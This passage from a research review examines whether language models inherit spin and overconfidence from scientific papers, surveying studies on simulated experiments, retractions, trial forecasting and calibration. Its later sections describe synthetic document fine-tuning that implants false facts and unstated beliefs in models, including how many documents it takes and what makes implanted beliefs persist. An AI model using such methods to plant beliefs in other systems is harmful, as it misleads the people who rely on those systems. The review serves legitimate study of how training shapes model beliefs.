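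The best-known predictions come from simulation. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 preregistered survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, equalling or beating the accuracy of human forecasters. The journal version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that correlations stayed high for studies not yet published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so the model can't simply have been recalling results.

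The journal version also reports that the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes. The correlation can still be high, because it does not depend on scale. If three treatments shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is three times the actual shift.

Inherited optimism could explain GPT-4's overestimates, but GPT-4 was simulating participants, and that can exaggerate effects for other reasons. The experiments were preregistered and some were unpublished, so the real effects should be fairly free of publication bias. A model that reproduced the usual published effect sizes would therefore overestimate them.

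Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) simulated 156 published experiments in psychology and management with language models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, and they generally overestimated effect sizes. A purely statistical problem could produce much of what looks like a strong tendency to expect success.

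### How low variance inflates an effect

Simulated people often give very similar answers. Suppose a message raises real people's support for a policy by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. Cohen's d is then 0.2/1 = 0.2. With 50 people per group, the standard error of d is also about 0.2, so the effect is one standard error from zero and not significant.

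Now suppose a model gets the shift of 0.2 points exactly right, but its simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.25. Cohen's d becomes 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, which is about four standard errors from zero. The narrow spread alone has quadrupled the standardised effect and made a null result significant, without publication bias or any overestimate of the message's effect.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) simulated 14 psychology experiments with GPT-4o and three small models, at several temperatures. At the two lowest temperatures, where answers vary least, 12 effects were larger than 4 standard deviations, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the human studies they used for comparison exceeded 2. In most of the experiments, the simulated effects shrank as the temperature rose.

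Researchers can generate large simulated samples at almost no cost, which makes the problem worse. With 1,000 answers per group, an effect of only 0.1 standard deviations is statistically significant.

The direction of the newly significant effects could help distinguish low variance from inherited optimism. Low variance magnifies any small difference the model produces, in either direction, so where people show no effect, the simulated difference should support the original hypothesis only about half the time. If the model had learned a bias toward hypotheses succeeding, the difference would support the hypothesis more often. That result still wouldn't prove inherited optimism, because a model can often infer the hypothesis from the experimental materials and answer accordingly.

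Exaggeration also varies a great deal between models. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used language models to simulate an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. They measured the label's effect by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the label explains after allowing for other factors. This was about 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2 and 0.001 for Gemma 2 (9 billion weights). For Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights), it was 0.168, more than 50 times the human figure.

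GPT-5.2, the largest model, has almost certainly learned from more scientific papers than the Llama model, the smallest. If published effect sizes were the main cause of exaggeration, it would be odd for Llama to exaggerate so much and GPT-5.2 not at all. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that large simulated effects often come from models portraying people crudely, and that better models can avoid doing so.

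### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Low variance can't explain every error. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured effects in percentage points, without dividing by the standard deviation. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Participants then reported their beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental actions. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from a profile of that person.

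The individual answers were about as realistic as those of two simple regression models, but the treatment effects were much less accurate:

| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The regressions had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to real participants' answers. Even so, a simulation can look realistic and still get the effects wrong. Across countries, the correlation between error in individual answers and error in effects was only 0.10. Showing the models answers from similar respondents made their individual answers more realistic but the effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome.

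These averages leave out the direction of the error, so they can't show whether the models were too optimistic. Li and Ji looked more closely at three of the treatments and found that the models overestimated effects on beliefs and policy support but underestimated an effect on action. This seems to be partly because the models tied actions too closely to attitudes. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 in people and 0.39 in the simulated answers. A model that overestimates how much people act on their beliefs will misjudge many interventions, even if the papers it was trained on had no spin.

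### A weak test of direct forecasts

Direct forecasts avoid the problems of role play, but the most striking figure on them comes from a weak test. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) built a system that designs social experiments and runs them on simulated people, then described the experiments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the results. GPT-4 usually got the direction of the effects right, but it overestimated 10 of the 12, and its predicted effects were on average 13.2 times too large.

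GPT-4 was trying to predict results that also came from GPT-4, which had played buyers and sellers haggling over a mug, a judge and a defendant at a bail hearing, a job candidate, and bidders at an auction. The comparison shows that the model's forecasts differ from the results of its own role play, but not that it overestimates effects on real people.

The average is also sensitive to outliers. If it is the mean of 12 ratios, a model could score 13.2 by getting 11 effects exactly right and making one 147 times too large. Some of the effects were naturally small numbers, such as the change in the chance of a deal for each extra dollar in the buyer's budget. A model that handles the units poorly could easily overestimate those without any general tendency to predict that experiments succeed.

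### Retracted papers

Another way to test what a model has learned is to ask it about findings that have since been corrected. Retractions are a clear case, because the journal has formally withdrawn the paper.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three downloadable models on 161 retracted articles that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' estimated training cutoffs. The models had no web access, so they had to rely on their weights and the prompt. GPT-OSS 120B described 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%.

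These figures probably understate how many retractions the models could identify. The prompt included the title and abstract, with an instruction to answer a question about the article "from its title and abstract". An abstract rarely mentions its own retraction, so a model that followed the instruction literally would nearly always answer no. Many of the models' explanations suggest that this happened. A typical explanation was that "the provided text" did not indicate a retraction. Thelwall also suspects that the models only scanned the text for signs of a retraction.

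Some evidence suggests that the correct answers reflect real knowledge. All three models identified the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas independent answers at the same rates would have produced about 0.5 such cases. The models also rarely made false claims of retraction, with 28 against about 48,800 correct answers when they saw titles and abstracts from a large set of other articles.

But most of the models' detailed explanations were wrong, even for articles they correctly called retracted. Gemma, for example, attributed the retraction of a paper on near-ambient superconductivity to fabricated data and problems with reproducibility. The official notice instead cited issues with the measurements, the data processing and the origin of the materials. Gemma may have learned that the paper had problems without learning what they were.

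To test whether a model knows what has happened to a paper since publication, a researcher could give it only the title and authors and ask. It would also help to ask about the finding itself, because a model might know that a claim of superconductivity had been discredited without connecting this to a particular paper.

Even if a better prompt confirmed that models miss most retractions, this would not show that they had inherited spin. A famous paper may appear in the training data many times, along with citations and news stories, while its retraction notice appears once or twice. A model could therefore learn the claim better than the correction, and treat a retracted finding as reliable, even if every author and journalist had described the study accurately at the time.

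### Findings that failed to replicate

A more relevant test could use Chauhan's example, ego depletion. A researcher could ask a model, without giving it a source, whether self-control runs down with use, and check whether its confidence reflects the failed replication. Repeating this for many findings, some that held up and some that did not, would show whether the model is too confident in the original papers' claims. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

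Saynova and colleagues come closest, though they had models simulate participants instead of asking them about the findings. Their 14 experiments came from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies, mostly with larger samples. Nine of the 14 effects had replicated and five had not. If the original papers had strongly shaped the models' answers, the simulated participants should have reproduced the five failed effects as well as the other nine.

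They mostly did not. The table gives counts for two of the models, calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures. The totals vary because the researchers left out experiments in which a model gave too many unusable answers.

| Model and temperature | Reproduced effects that replicated in people | Reproduced effects that failed to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.1 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
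| GPT-4o, 0.5 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-4o, 1.0 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B, 0.1 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B, 0.5 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B, 1.0 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 |

Mistral's results count against inherited optimism, since it reproduced only one failed effect at any of these temperatures. But at low temperatures it reproduced few effects of any kind. The researchers also counted an experiment as a failure when the model's answers were too uniform to calculate an effect, which makes a repetitive model look sceptical. GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.0 did the opposite of what one would hope, but with only four failed effects in the comparison, a single different answer would change that result.

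Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, so all four models may have learned from the failed replications as well as from the original studies. Even if a model treats an effect as real, it might not show that effect when simulating a participant.

### Reanalyses that stay close to the published result

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can check published results by reanalysing the data. For each of 180 studies, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the dataset and a one-sentence claim, and told it to write and run its own statistical code. Although the model had a source in front of it, the study is relevant here because the model's answers were closer to the published literature than to independent human analyses of the same claims.

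For 82 of the studies, the researchers could compare the model's effect sizes with those of human analysts who had reanalysed the same claims in an earlier project. The model's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. It also reached the original paper's conclusion in 95% of these studies, compared with 83% for the human analysts.

One possible explanation is memorisation. The papers came out between 2009 and 2018, so the model may have seen them in training, and partly remembering the results could lead it to choose an analysis that reproduces them. To test this, Holtdirk and colleagues gave the model only the reference and the claim and asked for the effect size. They flagged studies where its answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure, and found that the results were largely robust. They also found no sign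 of copying in the model's reasoning. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out subtler effects. A model that can't state a paper's effect size might still remember which variables the study used.

Another result counts against simple recitation. When a study's original data were unavailable, the model received data from a replication instead, and it recovered the published effect less often in those cases. A model repeating the published figure from memory would have given it with either dataset.

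The paper in the prompt is a more obvious explanation, because it could lead the model to the same variables and controls the authors chose. Removing the methods section, or everything except the abstract, made little difference. The model came within 0.05 of the published effect in 24% of studies with the full paper and in 22% with only the abstract. But every version included the abstract, and the claim itself specified which result to look for.

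The human analysts could also choose any defensible analysis, whereas the model was told to test the focal claim, so some of the gap between the correlations may reflect this difference in the task. Both correlations are also uncertain because they are based on 82 studies. Their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.27 to 0.62 and −0.11 to 0.32, and a few extreme estimates could change either correlation considerably.

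A closer match to the published effects would indicate overestimation only if those effects were larger than the data support. The result is consistent with inherited optimism, but at least as consistent with a model faithfully following the paper in its prompt.

### Lee's test on clinical trials

Lee's paper proposes a more direct test using 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry. Researchers would give several models only what was known at the start of each trial (the hypothesis, drug, disease, phase and design). Each model would estimate the probability that the trial succeeded, and researchers would compare the estimates with the outcomes. Lee expects models to assign "systematically higher success probabilities" to trials that failed.

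The idea is good, but the proposed measures could miss the bias or indicate bias where there is none. One of them is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen successful trial a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks the trials, so adding 20 percentage points to every forecast would leave it unchanged, as long as none went past 100%.

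The other main measure is the range of probabilities that a model gives to failed trials. Even an unbiased forecaster's probabilities for these trials will look too high. If half of all trials succeed and a forecaster knows nothing else, 50% is the right estimate for every trial, including those that fail. Detecting optimism therefore requires comparing the average forecast with the success rate across all trials, both successful and failed. If 150 of 300 trials succeeded and the model's forecasts averaged 65%, it would be too optimistic by 15 percentage points.

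A model may also have read the results of completed trials, so it could recall them instead of predicting them. Lee proposes a second experiment that adds records of successful trials, failed trials or both to the prompt, and predicts that successes alone will make forecasts worse. The result would be useful, but it would show how the prompt influences forecasts, not what the model's weights contain.

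Nobody seems to have run Lee's test as described, but two teams have come close. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting competition around trials with no public results at the cutoff date. For two sets of past trials, 554 in all, they used automated searches to exclude any trial whose results had already appeared online. They then checked 50 by hand, spending up to four hours on each, and found that 49 had no results already online. The other was ambiguous because the lead investigator had posted a blurry photo of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

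Most of the questions were about whether a treatment would do significantly better than the comparator on a particular outcome. Simple machine-learning methods performed about as well as language models and sometimes better, so the language models were not especially good at predicting which trials would succeed. Low accuracy could come from predicting too many successes, too many failures or a mixture, and Wang and colleagues compare methods by overall performance, which doesn't separate these errors.

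Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked models for effect sizes instead of probabilities of success. This helps because a trial of an effective treatment can still fail if it is too small to detect the benefit. Three models read the registered plans of 655 trials and predicted the difference between groups in the share of patients with a given outcome, with a 90% interval for each prediction. If the intervals were well calibrated, about 90% of them would contain the reported result. Only 70% of Claude Sonnet 5's intervals did, and between 58% and 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B.

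The models were therefore overconfident about how precisely they could predict a trial's result. This is different from optimism about treatments, because an interval that is too narrow can miss the result whether the drug did better or worse than expected.

Koyun also measured how much the models' accuracy depended on knowing the treatment. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 57% lower than that of always guessing the average effect when it could see which treatments the trial compared, and 46% lower when the researcher hid them. The model could partly guess the hidden treatments, because a trial's disease and outcome often suggest the type of drug. Still, much of its success came from knowing what trials of a given kind usually find. Any inherited optimism could therefore be in these general expectations as much as in beliefs about particular drugs.

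When Koyun swapped the two groups, the predicted effect changed direction in 86% of the comparisons where the original prediction was not close to zero. The model was therefore not simply favouring whichever treatment the prompt presented as new. It may still overestimate how well drugs work in general, since a model that did so would also reverse its prediction when the drug and the placebo changed places.

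The models' predictions may still reflect memorized trial results. For Llama, 217 comparisons came from trials that finished and reported after its training cutoff. Information about the treatment reduced Llama's squared error by 1% in these comparisons and by 10% in the rest, as expected if it had memorized some of the older results. But the difference was well within the range of chance, and too few trials finished and reported after the Claude models' later cutoffs to repeat the check for them.

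Koyun mentions in passing a 2024 finding that language models matched a specialised system at predicting whether trials would succeed, but missed negative trials. This is the best hint of the bias Lee expects, since an optimistic model would miss failures. The misses could also result from where the researchers set the threshold for counting a forecast as a success. Models aren't always optimistic either, and in at least one test frontier models were underconfident about biological hypotheses.

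Koyun's data could provide a better answer, because the release includes each model's individual predictions. Someone could subtract the reported effects from the predicted ones and see whether the average error favours the treatment. They would first have to mark which outcomes are better when higher, such as remission, and which are worse, such as deaths. They would also have to allow for trials that never posted results, because if sponsors post failures less often than successes, an optimistic model would seem better calibrated than it is.

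## Where overstatement enters during training

A model that overstates findings may have learned to do so in pretraining or post-training, and the method for choosing words from its probabilities can make the overstatement stronger or weaker. Theory gives a fairly exact prediction for pretraining, and researchers have tested parts of that prediction by comparing base models with assistants and by training models on text written for the tests.

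### What next-token training copies

At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss smaller. Suppose that 60% of the abstracts of nonsignificant trials end in a spun conclusion, close to the 58% that Boutron, Dutton and colleagues found, and that nothing earlier in an abstract shows which kind of conclusion is coming. If the model gives spun conclusions a total probability of q, its average loss on that choice is

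−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

Suppose 60% of the abstracts of some kind in the training corpus contain spin, and a model continuing such an abstract produces spin with probability q. The model's expected cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67 nats. The loss rises to 0.87 at q = 0.3 and to 0.98 at q = 0.9, so training moves the model towards the corpus rate whether q starts too low or too high. A perfectly fitted base model that continues such abstracts will spin about 60% of them.

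That assumes the software draws words at random according to the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the likeliest word. If the spin depends on a single word choice, such as "effective" or "ineffective", the share of abstracts with spin then rises from 60% to 100%. Temperatures between 0 and 1 raise it less, to 64% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.2. Decoding can therefore make spin more common than it was in the training data, even if training did not.

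Always choosing the likelier kind of conclusion can also make spin less common than in the training abstracts, because the earlier part of a real abstract contains clues to its conclusion. Suppose that half of the abstracts open their results with a favourable subgroup and have a spun conclusion 90% of the time, while the other half have one 30% of the time. Overall, 60% of the conclusions are spun. A model that always chose the likelier kind would spin all of the first half and none of the second, or 50% overall. Experiments on finished assistants don't settle which effect is more common. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad summaries at a temperature of 0, whereas Belem and colleagues found more added certainty.

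The 60% figure also applies only when a model is continuing an abstract. A patient's question doesn't look like the start of one, and the model has learned the style of more cautious texts too, such as systematic reviews. So we can't tell from this argument how much spin the answer will contain.

A model might even learn which texts are usually right. In one experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on contradictory descriptions of invented chatbots from two news sources. Other training examples agreed with one source more often than with the other, and in every condition the models learned to give the more reliable source's answer. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raises the same possibility. If press releases often clash with later evidence and systematic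 reviews seldom do, a model could learn to discount press releases.

This is harder to learn from the scientific literature than it was in the experiment, because a spun abstract and the review that corrects it are usually separate documents published years apart. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in language models, found that models struggle with a fairly simple version of the task. It points out that models often don't see several documents on one subject together during training, and suggests labelling training documents with details such as their web domain.

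### What hedges mean to a base model

The most direct study of certainty in pretraining text is *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, within a public training corpus called the Pile. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write phrases like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often hedge to be polite.

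GPT-3 seems to have learned this pattern. It answered trivia questions correctly 47% of the time when the researchers began its answer with a hedge, and 40% when they began it with a booster. On one set of questions, GPT-4 showed a smaller gap (82% with hedges and 79% with boosters). Nobody retrained a model on altered text, so the link to the corpus is a correlation, but it is hard to see why else a booster would make answers worse.

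Counting boosters (words that signal certainty) is a poor way to measure how much overstatement a training corpus contains. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" and found that only three expressed complete certainty. Another 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, went further by training a model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, which shows that it had learned some history. But it hedged less when it knew less, using hedging phrases in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar kinds of question and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. This is probably because officials in old Chinese texts often say "this foolish minister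 does not know" and then answer in detail.

Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a base model hedges. They compared their model with English and Japanese ones, which differ from it in much more than convention, and they measured hedging by counting keywords. The comparison of 8.3% with 3.5% also rests on seven snapshots of a single training run. All eight models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.56 billion weights.

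Still, both studies suggest that hedging in a base model depends largely on genre. If so, a model pretrained on abstracts would inherit the habit of writing "may" where abstracts usually do, however strong the evidence in a particular case.

### How preference training removes hedges

Post-training changes how often models hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained a hedge or booster. When the prompt asked for an expression of certainty, 20% of answers contained boosters and 14% contained hedges. Of the answers with boosters, 47% were wrong.

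The researchers then compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. The base models used more hedges than boosters, as did a version of GPT-3 that had learned only from example answers. The versions trained on human preferences used more boosters than hedges.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers during post-training. They gave it questions about capital cities, followed by different opening phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices in the reward model's training data leaned slightly the same way. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Boosters were also a little more common in rejected answers, so people preferred plain statements to both hedged and boosted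 ones.

A model can overstate a finding just by stating it without a hedge. In a related experiment, people relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that expressed certainty, but when an answer was hedged, they looked it up themselves about 90% of the time. If post-training turns "may reduce the risk" into "reduces the risk", readers will probably take the claim as certain, even when no spun abstract is involved.

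This evidence has limits even for the models of its time. An answer without hedging is appropriate when the question is about a capital city, but raters might reward caution when it is about a cancer drug. They may also have rejected some hedged answers because those answers were worse in other ways.

Later evidence is mixed. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sharply reduced phrases such as "let me reconsider" in a model's answers to a maths test, so post-training can remove signs of doubt in other ways too. But in Belem and colleagues' news task, GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them. Developers can evidently produce assistants that err towards caution, so the 2024 pattern may not hold for all assistants.

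### Calibration before and after post-training

Newer studies have mostly compared numerical measures of confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why base models might be well calibrated without being trained for it. If a model were 70% confident in a group of answers but right about only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from those answers. Pretraining should remove such easily corrected errors, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer.

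They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on trivia and maths. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many assistants were not, usually because they were overconfident. Base models became underconfident on maths when they reasoned step by step.

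Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect:

| Model | Base model | After post-training, no chat format | After post-training, chat format |
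|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated, and the chat format added a little more error. The models were also, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer that appeared as their own than in the same answer from a user, depending on how the researchers asked. A model that checks its own summary for spin may therefore be too lenient.

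It is less clear which part of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained only on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one further trained on preferences became much worse. This fits their theory, because training on example answers uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, while preference training does not. But in *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that every kind of post-training they tested harmed calibration in Olmo 2, whose developers publish a version from each stage. The two teams used different models and measures of confidence. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the words in an answer, which depend on phrasing as well as on the facts.

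Benchmark incentives may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training for high scores favours guessing.

These studies make post-training a likely cause of general overconfidence, but they don't rule out pretraining as a source of spin. Base models' probabilities are better calibrated than the confidence they state in words. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage, even the base models did badly, with an average error of about 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the assistants in chat format.

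A more basic problem is that pretraining calibrates a model to its corpus, which is nearly always right about trivia but may be wrong about a drug. Suppose a drug does nothing, but 60% of the texts that discuss it call it effective. A base model that gives "effective" a probability of 60% matches the texts perfectly but is wrong about the drug. Tests on trivia would never reveal this error, which is the one that matters most for inflated beliefs.

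### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to look for the training documents behind an answer. Outsiders can't do this for most models because they don't have the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about 41 models from 17 families, stresses that access to a model's weights does not ensure access to its data. A description of post-training can't replace the data either.

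The OLMo models are an exception. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that quickly finds word-for-word matches between passages in these models' answers and their full training data, including post-training data. A researcher could ask OLMo to write up a nonsignificant trial, then check whether a phrase such as "trend toward improvement" appears mainly in journal abstracts or in the example answers from post-training.

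A match between a model's output and a training document does not prove that the document caused the output. A stock phrase will match many documents, and the model might have written it even without most of them. An inflated belief is even harder to trace, because the model can express it in words that appear nowhere in the corpus. Short answers are also hard to trace. *DebugLM* (2026) reports that a standard keyword search failed to identify the source dataset of any answer in one test with short outputs. DebugLM instead trains a model to report which dataset its answer draws on, but developers would have to add the necessary labels during training.

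### Implanting false facts

Controlled training gives better evidence of cause, because the researchers decide what the text asserts. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers that treat a false claim as true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues used this method in *Believe It or Not* (2025) to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time. For each fact, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

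They then tested how deeply the model held each claim. After training a model to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

Most of the plausible claims, such as a golfer's supposed refusal to join a rival tour, survived these tests. Absurd claims held up less well. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised nearly every spun abstract but was still swayed by them. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed the implanted beliefs, so it may not correct beliefs inflated by spin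 either.

Claims that appeared only in the prompt were much weaker: models used them in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that this weakness remained even after researchers trained models to accept facts from a marked part of the prompt. It should therefore be easier to argue a model out of spin in a pasted abstract than out of spin it absorbed in training.

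Slocum and colleagues found that a false claim took hold better when the model had given it a higher probability before training. That probability explained close to 60% of the variation on most tests. Spun claims are usually plausible, since many drugs do work and the exaggeration is often small, so they resemble the false claims that took hold best, and a model might absorb them too.

Quantity also matters, since beliefs typically began to shift after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Few clinical trials get close to that much coverage, so one spun abstract may have little effect on what a model believes. A general message that appears in many thousands of papers, such as that new cancer drugs are better than old ones, is more likely to have an effect.

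With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, making them more varied also greatly increased how far the claim spread to related topics, though it hardly changed the answers to direct questions. An overstatement that passes from an abstract to a press release and then to several news stories reaches the model in this varied form.

By contrast, the apparent credibility of the sources had little effect. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, barely changed the results, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests. In other experiments, models learned to follow reliable sources, but their training data included two sources that disagreed and evidence about which was right. Here, every document about the claim supported it. A model may therefore learn to discount press releases only when its training data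 also contains evidence that they are wrong.

### Beliefs that the training text does not state

Most abstracts never claim that treatments in general work, so a model would have to inherit that optimism from many separate claims about particular treatments. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that training can instil a general belief in a similarly indirect way. The researchers fine-tuned ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of about 343 reactions expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but almost never named it.

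The researchers tested the models on a questionnaire that gave six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of question not covered in training, the models chose the reply for the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect. Training only on the half of the sentences that revealed the belief least had a smaller effect, but relative to its size, it spread just as widely.

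The belief also changed how often the models chose "I don't know". When that was not an option, models trained on reactions from someone who felt incapable answered as many factual questions correctly as those trained on the opposite belief. When it was an option, the first group chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the second on questions that both could answer. Training can therefore change how readily a model asserts things without changing its factual knowledge. An assistant that learns a confident manner from its example answers could overstate findings even if its knowledge of them were accurate.

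How the text presented the reactions made a difference. The table shows the average rise, in percentage points, in how often three models chose the trained belief:

| Presentation of the same sentences | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own written record of its thoughts | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
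| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Papers and news stories in a pretraining corpus are more like the worksheet or the other person's thoughts than like the model's own replies. If the same pattern holds for science, one overstated sentence in the post-training examples would influence the model more than one in an abstract, although pretraining contains far more sentences.

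Wu and colleagues also diluted one model's training text by replacing some of the reactions. The trained belief weakened more when the replacements expressed a different belief than when they were neutral. Critical reviews and failed replications may likewise offset spin better than the same amount of unrelated text does.

These results bear only indirectly on spin. The beliefs concerned the self, and a belief about whether drugs work may not form in the same way. Part of the shift may also reflect a general preference for certain statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 6.1 points of the shift remained after the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening, and this remainder was not specific to the trained belief. The researchers use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses, and they did not test how the models responded to contrary evidence.

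### Why invented facts are an imperfect stand-in

Both experiments fine-tuned finished assistants, whereas developers pretrain a model and then post-train it. The results therefore can't show whether post-training would have removed an inflated belief, hidden it behind cautious wording, or strengthened it.

The invented text was also far more concentrated than spin is in a real corpus. The 40,000 synthetic documents for one false fact contained about 20 million tokens and made up half the documents in the fine-tuning mix. In a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same text would be one part in 500,000. Slocum and colleagues found that documents worked best when they were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly. Real papers don't reliably meet either condition. A spun abstract often gives the nonsignificant P value a sentence or two before the conclusion, and other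 papers on the same drug may contradict that conclusion.

Most of the implanted facts were also either true or false, whereas spin is a matter of degree. The breast cancer abstract reported a hazard ratio of 0.92 and called the drug "at least as effective". A model that had learned the spin might predict a ratio of 0.85, and a test in which the model only picks the true statement from a pair could miss the difference.

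These differences mostly make an invented fact easier to absorb than spin, but some have the opposite effect. Pretraining adjusts all of a model's weights, whereas both experiments trained only small add-on sets, and real overstatements recur for decades across thousands of treatments. Fine-tuning therefore shows that training text can instil false beliefs and beliefs the text never states, but not how much real papers do so. Measuring that would require pretraining models on matched corpora that differ only in how strongly the papers state their findings.

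## How to measure inherited spin

An experiment on inherited spin needs a way to score how strongly an answer states a finding and a way to change the spin in a model's training text while keeping everything else the same. Several scoring tools exist, but none is reliable enough to use without human checks. Nobody seems to have trained models on texts that differ only in spin, so the training design below is a proposal.

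### Scales of claim strength

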